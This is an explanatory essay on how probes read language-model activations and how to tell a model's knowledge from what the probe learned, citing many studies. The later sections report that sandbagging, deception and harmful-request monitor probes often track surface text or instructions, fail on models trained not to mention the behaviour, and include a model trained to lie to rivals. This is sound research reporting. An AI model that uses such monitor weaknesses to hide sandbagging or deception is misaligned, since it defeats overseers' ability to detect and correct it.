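# Probing what a language model knows, and how to tell the model's knowledge from what the probe has learned

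## What is a probe, and what is it meant to show?

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. By training on very large amounts of writing, it learns grammar, facts and many skills. Nobody programs these in by hand, so its makers have to find out afterwards what it has learned, and a probe is a tool for doing so. The most common kind is a small classifier that a researcher trains on the numbers inside a finished model, to see whether they predict some property of the text, such as the part of speech of a word or the truth of a sentence. The word "probe" also covers other things that researchers train or tune to draw out what a finished model knows, such as an optimised prompt, a small amount of further training, or a second language model. The property or skill being tested is called the target task. Probes are hard to interpret because they also learn, so a probe that does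 well may have learned the target task itself instead of revealing what the model knows.

### From text to activations

A language model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Most present language models are transformers, in which each layer updates a token's vector by mixing in information from other tokens' vectors, an operation called attention, and then transforming the result with a small feed-forward network. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, so a token's vector is a running sum, which researchers call the residual stream.

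The numbers at any point in this process are the model's activations. The vector of activations for an input at a given layer is the model's representation of that input at that layer. The word "bank" starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "bank loan", but some layers later the two vectors differ because attention has added information from the neighbouring words.

After the last layer, a matrix turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the results. The program then picks either the most likely token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A written answer therefore shows only a small part of what the model computed to produce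 it.

### What an answer leaves out

How much the summary can lose is plain from an experiment by Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* They gave a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, 1,200 sets of premises with a candidate conclusion and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the conclusions were valid; the rest differed from a valid one by a single change of meaning. The model answered YES all 1,200 times, which is an accuracy of exactly 50%. A linear classifier on its layer-18 activations, trained only on proofs with other logical structures, told valid from invalid with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

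The model's verdict can mostly be read from its output, without a probe. The difference between its YES and NO logits ranked the conclusions with an AUC of 0.89. Accuracy was low almost entirely because every difference fell on the YES side of zero. Moving the cut-off, a single number, raised accuracy to 81%, and putting four worked examples in the prompt raised it to about 82%.

Factual recall shows a similar gap. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. For each question, the researchers collected up to a thousand different answers from the model and added the true one if it was missing. They measured knowledge as the share of correct–incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One question was which company produces the Volvo B58 bus. Scoring answers by Gemma 2 9B's probability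 of generating them ranked 3 of the 8 pairs correctly. Asking the model whether each answer was true, and scoring by the probability of "True", ranked 5 correctly. A linear probe on its hidden states ranked all 8 correctly, although the model never produced the full name "Volvo Buses" in a thousand attempts.

Across models and question types, the probe beat the best score based on output probabilities by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. The method also calls for caution, because Villuri and colleagues found that when a model generates its own answers and a probe sorts right from wrong, ten simple features of the visible answer text did as well as probes on hidden states, or better. Gekhman and colleagues compare candidate answers to the same question, which removes differences in difficulty between questions, but a probe that had only learned what right answers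 look like could still have an advantage. The evidence that the models encode knowledge they don't express seems stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much.

### How to build a probe

The standard procedure has changed little in ten years.

1. Freeze the model. Nothing that happens while the probe trains may alter the model's weights. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who brought in the name, compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network.
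2. Collect labelled examples of the target task, say sentences with the part of speech of every word, or questions paired with right and wrong answers.
3. Run each example through the model and store the representation at a chosen layer and token.
4. Train a classifier to predict the label from the stored vector. It normally sees nothing else, neither the text nor the model's reply.
5. Test it on examples that it did not train on.

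*LUMOS* (2026) is a recent example. It takes one correct and one incorrect answer to each question, appends each to the question, and stores the last token's state at every layer. It then trains a separate classifier for each layer and chooses the layer with the best AUC on a development set before using the test set. The development set matters because a model with forty layers gives forty chances of a lucky score, and choosing the best layer on the test data would mean reporting some of that luck as knowledge.

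A probe's labels determine what it learns to predict. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) trained two linear probes on the same activations, one to predict the true answer and one to predict the option the model would choose. The two probes sometimes gave different answers. The truth probe was right more often than the model was, and the choice probe was even more accurate at predicting the model's choice, often above 90%.

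The simplest classifier is the linear probe. In the notation of Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, it predicts a label $y$ from a representation $h$ by

$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b)$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each possible label, and each row is a direction in the space of activations. A label's score is the sum of the numbers in $h$, weighted by the numbers in that label's row, plus the label's constant from $b$. A linear probe can find a property only if the property lies along such directions.

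A multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, probe puts a hidden layer in between:

$$y \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h))$$

Here $g$ sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the others alone, which lets the probe combine features nonlinearly. Suppose one direction in $h$ records whether a sentence contains a negation, and another records whether the sentence would be true without it. The sentence is true when exactly one of those holds, which a small MLP can compute but a weighted sum of the two cannot. So if an MLP probe predicts truth correctly, the model may have represented the truth of the sentence, or the probe may have worked it out from the two features.

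MLP probes are also much larger than linear probes. For a model with vectors of 4,096 numbers and a set of 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 184,000 adjustable numbers, while an MLP probe with Hewitt and Liang's default of 1,000 hidden units has over four million. Smaller MLP probes are common. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), for example, uses ones with 256 hidden units. Researchers who prefer linear probes say they want to find information that is easy to extract. Those who prefer MLPs reply that a model may well store useful properties in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

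### Probes that are not classifiers

The oldest way to question a language model is to write a prompt by hand, adjusting only the wording. Early studies of factual knowledge counted a fact as known if the model could fill the gap in a sentence such as "The capital of France is ___". Such a prompt has no training data, apart from anything its author learned by trying other phrasings. A few-shot prompt adds a handful of solved examples to the input. These are its only data, and the model's weights don't change.

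In an optimised text prompt, a search program chooses the words instead of a person. It swaps words in and out and keeps the changes that raise accuracy on a set of labelled examples, which may number in the hundreds or thousands. A soft prompt need not consist of real words. It is a short sequence of input vectors that gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts directly using the same sort of labelled set. Twenty such vectors in a model of width 4,096 contain about 82,000 adjustable numbers, which is on the scale of a linear probe.

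Light fine-tuning uses labelled examples of the task to change the model itself, either by updating its weights for a few steps or by training a small add-on part. The model therefore stays only approximately fixed. The less the training changes it, the stronger the case that the model already had the skill.

A verbalizer is a language model that turns another model's activations into words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two designs. Patchscopes requires no training. The researcher inserts a stored activation into a prompt written to make the model describe what the activation contains, and the model continues the text. LatentQA fine-tunes a separate model on many triples of activation, question and answer, until it can answer new questions about new activations. In both designs, the verbalizer has all the knowledge from its original training,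 which is far more than any small classifier could hold.

### Three things a success might mean

If a probe scores well on examples it has not seen, the weakest interpretation is that the representation contains the information. A stronger interpretation is that the model can use the information, so that some prompt or slight adjustment would make its output depend on it. The strongest is that the model uses the information in normal operation and would answer differently without it.

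A linear probe's success shows that information is present in a form that a weighted sum can pick out. Almost anything one could ask about a text is already present in the text, and no layer can add to that information. By the data processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $Z$ carries no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Yet when Alain and Bengio put linear probes into ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probes' error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% near the top of the network, because the information had become easier to extract. They illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and the bytes of an image file printed in hexadecimal. The bytes hold more information, but only the photograph helps a person who has to decide whether to run.

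Villuri and colleagues' small model shows how the readings can differ. The probe scored 0.96 on logical structures new to it, which is good evidence that the verdict was present. The model's score jumped to 82% with four examples in the prompt, which suggests that it could use the verdict. Under the plain prompt, the model always answered YES, so it did not use the verdict, at least in its final answer.

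A probe's score describes a model's representation, but it doesn't show whether later layers use the information the probe found there. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, attributes this limitation to training the model and the probe in separate steps. Barez and colleagues add that activations may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. The limitation matters in practice. *Detection Without Correction* (2026), a paper on false answers, reports that steering activations with the probe's signal did not correct the answers in any of seven models.

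### From word vectors to Gemini

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) traces linear probes to multi-voxel pattern analysis in neuroscience, in which researchers train linear classifiers on brain scans to decode what a person's brain represents at a given moment. In language processing, Belinkov names Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) as perhaps the first to use a similar method. They trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from static word vectors, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. In 2016 Shi, Padhi and Knight applied the method to the hidden states of a neural translation system. Unlike older translation systems, it had no built-in syntax, and they wanted to know how much it had learned on its own. Alain and Bengio's paper, on image models, came out the same year.

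Many studies of grammar followed. In *Holmes*, a benchmark built on linear probes, Waldis, Perlitz and colleagues reviewed 274 of them from 2015 to August 2023 and found that 74% relied on classifiers. Coverage was uneven, and even the most popular task, part-of-speech tagging, had been tested on only 23% of the models. Waldis and colleagues treat probe scores as an approximation of linguistic competence, Chomsky's term for a speaker's unconscious knowledge of a language, as distinct from how the speaker uses it. This reading is generous, because speakers draw on their competence, while a probe score by itself supports only the claim that the information is present.

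More recent work has turned from grammar to whether the model's answers are correct. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) took activations after a model had read a question but before it began to answer. Linear probes used these activations to predict whether the answer would be correct, in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. Probes trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions.

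Probes are also used outside research. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work that led Google DeepMind to put probes into the public versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes take one activation vector per token from a middle layer. Because the model computes those vectors anyway, the check takes less than a ten-thousandth of the computation needed for a language model to judge the request, with comparable accuracy. Such a monitor is useful as long as its score keeps tracking harmful requests, even if it doesn't establish what the model knows. Keeping the score reliable was difficult because probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and the team had to design new kinds of probe.

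## Why does a probe trained on something close to the test show so little?

A monitor like Gemini's only has to keep working, but a probe meant as evidence of what a model knows must also be one that would probably have failed on a model without that knowledge. Probes trained on labelled examples of the target task often don't meet this condition, because a model's representations keep nearly everything in the input text, and a strong enough probe can learn to work out the answer from the input itself.

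### Representations keep nearly all of the input

Several operations inside a transformer look as if they should destroy information. Attention, for example, mixes many vectors into one. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost never end in the same vector. Take two prompts $s$ and $s'$, and let $r(s;\theta)$ be the vector that a model with weights $\theta$ computes for the last token of $s$. The squared distance between the two vectors is

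$$D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

A transformer is built from very smooth functions, so $D$ is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a curve on a sheet of paper has no area. One can always construct weights that keep the two prompts apart, so $D$ is not zero for all weights. Randomly chosen weights therefore have probability zero of making the prompts collide. Training doesn't create collisions either, because a step of gradient descent can't flatten a region of weight space that has volume into one that has none.

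The experiments are consistent with the proof. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token vectors of 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no match at any layer of any model they tried. They also turned activations back into text with an algorithm that guesses one token at a time, runs each candidate through the model, and keeps the one whose vector matches the stored vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small, averaging 28 seconds per prompt.

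The proof applies to networks with random weights as well as trained ones, so even an untrained network preserves the whole text and every property that follows from it.

The vectors can keep the information without making it easy to read. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes inversion as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm needed a copy of the model and the vectors at every position in the text. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest two vectors in their sample were only 0.001 apart, and an ordinary probe may not be able to use a difference that small. The theorem guarantees only that a strong enough probe could recover the information.

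### Three sources of probe strength

Hewitt and Liang pointed out in 2019 that if a representation is a lossless encoding of the text, a probe can learn any task from it, given enough flexibility and enough labelled examples. For example, a probe that is itself a large neural network, trained on a million labelled sentences, can learn a task from the activations much as it would from the text. It should therefore succeed whether or not the model under study knows anything about the task.

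Real probes are weaker than that. Probe strength, meaning how well a probe could learn to do the target task on its own, depends on its capacity, its supervision and how close its training data is to the test.

Capacity is the range of functions the probe can compute. Hewitt and Liang saw its effect when they compared the mistakes of linear and MLP part-of-speech probes. The MLP probes often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, although the annotators had marked it as singular. The linear probes made this error much less often. Hewitt and Liang guess that the MLP found two separate features, one for names and one for words that look plural, and combined them itself, in which case the mistake came from the probe.

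Supervision is the information about a task that a probe gets from labelled examples. Each example adds a little, so 40,000 labelled sentences provide a good deal. When Hewitt and Liang cut the training set to a tenth or a hundredth of that size, part-of-speech probes kept most of their accuracy but lost much of their ability to memorise arbitrary labels. The same cuts badly hurt probes for a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically.

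A probe can learn a rule of grammar from its training examples, but it can't learn the capital of a country that never appeared in them. Success on unseen arbitrary facts is therefore harder to attribute to the probe's training, although prompts about facts can give away answers in other ways, which a later section covers.

Closeness is how much the training examples have in common with the test. It matters even when capacity and supervision are low. If all the true statements in a dataset are slightly longer than the false ones, a linear probe may need only a few dozen examples to learn to separate them by length, and it will keep scoring well as long as the test statements have the same flaw. Making the probe smaller doesn't help, because even a small probe can learn a length cue.

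### An invented example: does the model know whether brackets balance?

The following case and its probabilities are made up. A string of brackets balances if every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket after it. "(()())" balances, but "())(()" does not, even though it has three of each bracket. A researcher wants to know whether a language model can tell balanced strings from unbalanced ones. The model gives rambling answers when she asks in plain words, so she trains a soft prompt to get clear ones.

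She could train the prompt on several thousand bracket strings labelled "yes" or "no", and test it on new strings. But the prompt could learn a shortcut. Every balanced string has as many opening as closing brackets, begins with an opening one and ends with a closing one. Of the 982 unbalanced strings of ten brackets, only 28 also meet these conditions. If half the test strings are balanced and the other half are random unbalanced ones, a probe that checks the three conditions and ignores nesting is right about 98.6% of the time. Gradient descent could well find this rule, or something like it, even if the model doesn't represent how brackets nest.

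Or she could train the prompt on unrelated questions, such as whether a whale is a mammal or whether Peru is in Africa. This training can teach the model to answer yes or no, but nothing about brackets, since there are none in the data. If the model then sorts bracket strings correctly, it must already have had most of the ability.

Bayes' rule puts numbers on the difference. Let $K$ mean that the model has the knowledge and $S$ that the probe succeeds, say by scoring above 90%. Then

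$$\frac{P(K \mid S)}{P(\text{not } K \mid S)} = \frac{P(S \mid K)}{P(S \mid \text{not } K)} \times \frac{P(K)}{P(\text{not } K)}$$

The middle fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the factor by which a success should change the odds that the model has the knowledge. Suppose the odds start even, and the prompt trained on brackets succeeds with probability 0.98 if the model has the knowledge and 0.95 if it does not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.98/0.95, or about 1.03, so a success raises the researcher's probability that the model has the knowledge from 50% to about 51%. The prompt trained on other questions brings the ability out less reliably. If it succeeds with probability 0.60 when the model has the knowledge and 0.05 when it does not, its likelihood ratio is 12.

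| Training data of the prompt | Success if the model knows | Success if it does not | Belief after success | Belief after failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bracket strings | 0.98 | 0.95 | 51% | 29% |
| Unrelated yes/no questions | 0.60 | 0.05 | 92% | 30% |

A failure lowers the researcher's confidence by about the same amount in both cases. But the bracket-trained prompt fails only 3.5% of the time, so she will probably learn almost nothing from the experiment. The prompt trained on unrelated questions succeeds about a third of the time, and she learns a lot when it does.

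It misses 40% of the models that have the knowledge, so there is still a 30% chance that a model that fails has it. The bracket-trained prompt misses only 2% of those models, but it also wrongly finds knowledge in 95% of the models that lack it. The basic trade-off in choosing a probe is that extra capacity, more labels and closer training data all help bring out knowledge the model has, but also make it easier for the probe to succeed without that knowledge.

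The same trade-off appears in real data. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy, and MLP probes with one and two hidden layers reached 92.3% and 93.9%. The simple probe may have missed some syntax that the model had encoded nonlinearly, or the MLPs may have learned some syntax of their own. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these explanations, and the control tasks in the next section are an attempt to do so.

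A researcher can reduce false negatives by trying several weak probes. If a second prompt, trained on a different set of unrelated questions, failed independently of the first, the 30% would fall to 15%. The failures are probably not independent, though, because whatever stopped the first prompt from reaching the knowledge may well stop the second.

### Telltale text

The bracket example was built to contain a shortcut. Ordinary datasets also contain unplanned shortcuts, and researchers have recently found that these account for many high probe scores.

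*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (ICML 2026) studied probes that monitor a model for three unwanted behaviours: sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than it could), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In all three settings, the text often reveals the behaviour. A system prompt may tell the model to underperform, or the model may write down its plan while reasoning. When the researchers filtered out the tokens containing such evidence, the probes' AUC fell by 8 to 38 points, where a point is 0.01. A 38-point fall from 0.90, for instance, would leave a probe at 0.52, close to guessing.

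The researchers also trained models to show a behaviour without ever mentioning it. On these models the bias probe scored 0.58, against 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluation, and the sandbagging probe scored 0.51, against 0.89. This comparison is less direct, since the extra training could have changed how a model represents the behaviour. Still, a person reading the transcript could have found the evidence that the filtering removed. A sandbagging probe that depends on that evidence adds little to reading the transcript, and it would not help with a model that never mentions its sandbagging.

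Single words can do the same. *The Illusion of Intent*, another ICML paper, tested probes for malicious requests and found that removing highly predictive words lowered AUROC from 1.0 to below 0.10. The paper describes such probes as keyword counters, which may be right, but a keyword counter should score about 0.5 once its keywords are gone. A score near zero means that the probe ranked nearly every pair of malicious and harmless requests in the wrong order, so something in the activations still separated the classes, but the probe associated it with the wrong class.

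In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on last-layer activations to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The classifiers were right on more than 98% of held-out examples from the same datasets. They also trained a naive Bayes classifier, which used counts of words and short phrases, not the model's activations. Its accuracy was between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the words alone were nearly enough to solve the task.

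That doesn't prove the probes used the words, so the team used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content in the texts while keeping the sentence structure. A question about making a bomb, for example, became one about making bread. The probes correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of the edited texts harmless and called the rest malicious. When the team then paraphrased the same harmless texts to remove the phrasing of the harmful datasets, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The probes had evidently learned a good deal about how people phrase the entries in a dataset of harmful requests. Vocabulary also mattered, since the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process.

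Sometimes the cue and the label coincide completely. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested whether Qwen3-14B represents deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning differently. (Abductive reasoning means choosing the best explanation for some observations.) They took 250 questions of each kind, using a different benchmark for each, and a linear probe told the kinds apart with 100% accuracy. But the deductive questions were exactly the ones from LogiQA, and the abductive questions had two answer options while the others had four.

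Sahoo and colleagues then subtracted from the activations everything that a linear model could predict from the source benchmark, the number of options and the length of the response. Accuracy dropped to chance, and they conclude that the separation came entirely from format. That conclusion is too strong, because each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark. Subtracting the effect of the benchmark also subtracted the effect of the kind of reasoning, so accuracy would have dropped to chance even if the model had represented the three kinds perfectly. The experiment does show that the original 100% accuracy was uninformative. A better test would need several benchmarks for each kind of reasoning, or one benchmark that contains all three.

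Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's supposed ability to recognise that it is being tested, have a similar problem. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* varied the format of prompts independently of whether they came from a test. The probes mostly detected the structured layout typical of benchmarks and failed on free-form prompts.

### Truth probes on unfamiliar datasets

A probe that has learned the quirks of one dataset should do badly on a dataset with different quirks, and Wang and colleagues' probes did. After training on one set of harmful requests, they correctly flagged between 0% and 43% of the requests in two others. These figures may exaggerate the failure. Both test sets contained only harmful requests, so the accuracy depends heavily on the probe's cut-off, as it did for the small model in the first section that always answered YES. The probes might still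 have scored harmful requests higher than harmless ones, even when the harmful ones fell below the cut-off.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) ran a large transfer study with Llama-3.3-70B, using AUROC because it doesn't depend on a cut-off. They collected true and false statements of five types, from definitions and empirical facts to claims about fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one type scored above 0.95 on new statements of the same type and did well on the other four. This is much better evidence than a score on one dataset, because a cue that works for both geometry and *The Lord of the Rings* can't be specific to either subject.

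Two other datasets did not fit the pattern. In one, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again after a made-up user claimed expertise and gave an answer. They counted it as a lie when the model switched to the user's answer. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The probes for ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on both datasets, barely better than guessing. A probe trained on the pretend-dishonesty data scored 0.28 on ordinary statements, worse than guessing.

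Ying and colleagues trained one more probe on all the datasets together, and it did well on every one. They think the narrow probes failed because they had found only part of the model's representation of truth, not because the model lacks a general one. They are right that failed transfer doesn't prove absence. But the joint probe was trained on examples from every dataset in the test, which makes it stronger in both supervision and closeness to the test data. It could have built a "general" direction by adding up several specific ones, a possibility that Ying and colleagues raise themselves.

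Probes for deception have had similar trouble. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on Gemma 3 models of four sizes, using factual questions with a system prompt requesting either honest or false answers. The probes scored at least 0.998 on new questions. On a dataset in which the model contradicts its own estimated beliefs, the probe for the largest model scored 0.147. Training at the layer that worked best for the new dataset didn't fix the problem.

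Kumar also found that in 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model had ignored the instruction to lie and answered correctly. If the probe detected lies, it should have scored these examples differently from real lies. It scored them almost the same, with an AUROC of 1.000 for real lies and 0.998 for correct answers in the largest model. The obvious explanation is that the probe detected the instruction to lie. Kumar allows that it might have detected an intention to deceive, but the instruction is enough to explain the scores.

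A score of 0.147 raises the question of how a probe can be so reliably wrong. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, gives a mechanism. In his experiment, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the user asks for it. The model should tell the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. Now train a probe for the true bit on conversations with allies only. In those conversations the true bit and the answer the model ought to give are always the same, so nothing in the labels distinguishes a truth probe from a probe for the prescribed answer. With rivals the two are opposites, and since it is the same probe with the same scores,

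$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A probe that follows the prescribed answer will score near zero as a truth probe, even if the activations still encode the truth. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. He trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it always lied to rivals. A probe trained on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, while a probe trained on both scored 1.000. The true bit was therefore still readable, and the low score was no sign that the model had hidden it. The probe trained on both did have about twice as many examples, including labelled conversations with rivals. The prompt also stated the bit, so this probe may have read a copy of the input, as the lossless-encoding argument would predict. Jayabahu doesn't claim that the same mechanism explains low scores in other studies, though Kumar's would be a natural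 place to check for it.

### What held-out tests still let through

The usual precaution is to test a probe on examples it hasn't seen. How much this achieves depends on what "hasn't seen" means.

A random split is the weakest kind of held-out test. It puts different examples in the training and test sets, but the same words, topics and templates appear in both, so any cue that works in one works in the other. Jayabahu gives an example of how little such a test can reveal. He compared two probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one version of his prompt. One probe had been trained on that version and the other on a different version. Both were 100% accurate on held-out conversations with allies. On conversations with rivals, the probe trained on the same version scored 0.080 and the other scored 0.986.

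Keeping test words out of the training data stops a probe from relying on a memorised label for each word, but the probe can still use parts of words or position in the sentence. The plural "-s" that seems to have misled Hewitt and Liang's MLP probes is just as visible on a new word as on an old one. In the bracket example, a probe could be trained on round brackets and tested on square ones, but counting would work equally well on both.

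Testing a probe on different topics from those it was trained on rules out cues specific to one topic, but not cues that the topics share. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on honest and dishonest answers in one of three fields (geography, science or history) and tested it on the other two. The AUC was 1.000 in every case. But each field had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three followed the same template. The paper concedes that the probe may have learned this surface structure, and leaves testing on lies in a different format to later work.

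So researchers can also hold out templates or styles. Kumar's probes, trained on plain text, fell to chance in the largest model when the answers were written in the style of a pirate, a poet or a child. After training on plain text and four styles, they averaged 0.983 on four new styles. This is good evidence that the retrained probes were not relying on a cue tied to one style. But in all eight styles the lies came from an instruction to lie, so the new test could not separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of lying.

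Testing a probe on a dataset written by different people changes topic, template and style at once, so it is the hardest of these tests to pass by accident. But the writers can still share habits. People who write harmful requests for different benchmarks, for example, tend to use the same vocabulary. According to *The Illusion of Intent*, probes for malicious intent often transfer almost perfectly between datasets, yet these same probes performed far worse once the telltale words were gone.

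When a researcher can guess the shortcut, it is better to use examples on which it doesn't work. *The Illusion of Intent* does this with pairs of harmless and malicious prompts that share their vocabulary but differ in intent, and standard probes did poorly on them. For brackets, one would use only strings that have equal numbers of each bracket, start with an opening one and end with a closing one. The shortcut would then label every string balanced and be right about half of them. Making the strings longer would not have worked, since the shortcut still fails on only about 3% of random unbalanced strings of twenty brackets. This approach deals only with shortcuts somebody has thought of. Training the prompt on whales and Peru also rules out shortcuts nobody has thought of, provided they exist only in bracket strings, because they can't be learned from data without brackets.

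## Can a control task separate the probe's learning from the model's knowledge?

A held-out test restricts what a probe can carry over from its training examples. Researchers have also tried to measure the probe's contribution by running the same probe where the model has no relevant knowledge. They replace either the trained network with an untrained one or the real labels with random ones.

### An untrained network as a baseline

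For a random-model baseline, a researcher trains the same probe on the activations of a second network that has the same architecture as the model but random, untrained weights. The probe's performance on this network doesn't depend on anything the model learned in training.

In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) used such a baseline to compare networks trained to predict the next word, translate, copy the input sentence, or predict the sentences around it. The networks were LSTMs, which predate the transformer and read a sentence one word at a time, updating a running state. MLP probes with 1,000 hidden units predicted each word's part of speech (45 tags) and its CCG supertag, one of 1,327 labels that describe how the word can combine with its neighbours. Zhang and Bowman trained the probes on either all the labelled sentences or a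 random 1% of them.

| Source of the prediction | Parts of speech, all labels | Parts of speech, 1% | Supertags, all labels | Supertags, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each word's most common tag | 89.9% | 81.8% | 71.6% | 62.3% |
| Probe on an untrained network | 93.7% | 74.5% | 85.4% | 60.9% |
| Probe on a language model | 96.9% | 94.8% | 93.1% | 83.9% |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, it tagged parts of speech only 3.2 points more accurately on the language model, which had been trained on 63 million sentences, than on an untrained network. A reader who saw only the 96.9% accuracy would have greatly overestimated what the model had learned. With 1% of the labels, the gap grew to 20 points, and the probe on the untrained network did worse than simply assigning each word its most common tag.

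Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe on the untrained network was memorising. With enough labelled sentences, it could learn to identify a word and its neighbours from the hidden state, and memorise which tag went with that combination. To check, they trained classifiers to use a single hidden state to identify a word a few places away. The classifiers did better with hidden states from untrained networks than with those from any trained network, so the untrained networks did make memorising easier.

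That result also makes an untrained network harder to use as a baseline. Training seems to make the identities of words harder to read from the hidden states, so a trained network can score below an untrained one even if it has learned more grammar. One of the networks trained to predict surrounding sentences scored 92.2% on parts of speech with all the labels, below the untrained network's 93.7%. With 1% of the labels, it scored 83.4%, well above the untrained network's 74.5%. The comparison therefore depends on how much the probe can memorise, which a control task is meant to measure.

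### Random labels for words

In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, which keep the trained model, its activations and the sentences, and replace only the labels. Suppose a small corpus has four tags and contains the sentences "the dogs walk" and "the walk tired old dogs". The researcher proceeds as follows.

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the four tags at random for each word and write it down.
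3. Give every occurrence of a word its random tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a new probe of the same design on these labels, and test it on held-out sentences with labels from the same list.

The list might begin like this:

| Word | Real tag | Control label |
|---|---|---|
| the | determiner | noun |
| dogs | noun | verb |
| walk | verb in "the dogs walk", noun in "the walk" | adjective |
| old | adjective | verb |

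Grammar doesn't help the probe predict the control labels. "Walk" is labeled an adjective in both sentences, and a probe that hasn't been trained on "cats" can't infer its label from its similarity to "dogs". To get a control label right other than by chance, the probe has to identify the word from its vector and recall the label the list assigned to it.

A probe can only guess the control labels of words that weren't in its training data, which limits its control score. If 90 of every 100 words in the test sentences also occurred in training, a probe that memorized every training label would get those 90 right and guess a quarter of the other 10 correctly, for a score of 92.5%. Hewitt and Liang drew the control labels for their part-of-speech task in proportion to the frequencies of the real tags.

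Their other task was to find the word that each word depends on grammatically. For the control version, they randomly assigned each word one of three rules: always point to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last. A fixed random position wouldn't work as a label because sentences differ in length.

The measure they derived from this is selectivity:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the target task} - \text{accuracy on its control task}$$

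A selective probe does well on the real labels and badly on the random ones. Hewitt and Liang view a probe's results as depending on its own ability to learn as well as on the model's representations.

### What selectivity revealed about common probes

Hewitt and Liang tried the method on ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two LSTM layers. These are their part-of-speech results for the first layer:

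| Probe | Real tags | Control labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| The same MLP with dropout | 97.5% | 93.4% | 4.1 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was a tenth of a point more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, and more than 21 points more accurate on the random ones. It had far more capacity than the real task required. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 removed much of that extra capacity and barely reduced accuracy on the real tags.

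Dropout was the most popular way of keeping probes simple at the time. It switches off a random share of the probe's inputs and hidden units at each training step. It did not reliably help the MLPs, and in the table it slightly lowered their selectivity. A likely reason is that dropout is meant to reduce overfitting, where a probe does well on its training sentences and badly on new ones. A memorised word label works just as well in a new sentence, so there is little overfitting to correct.

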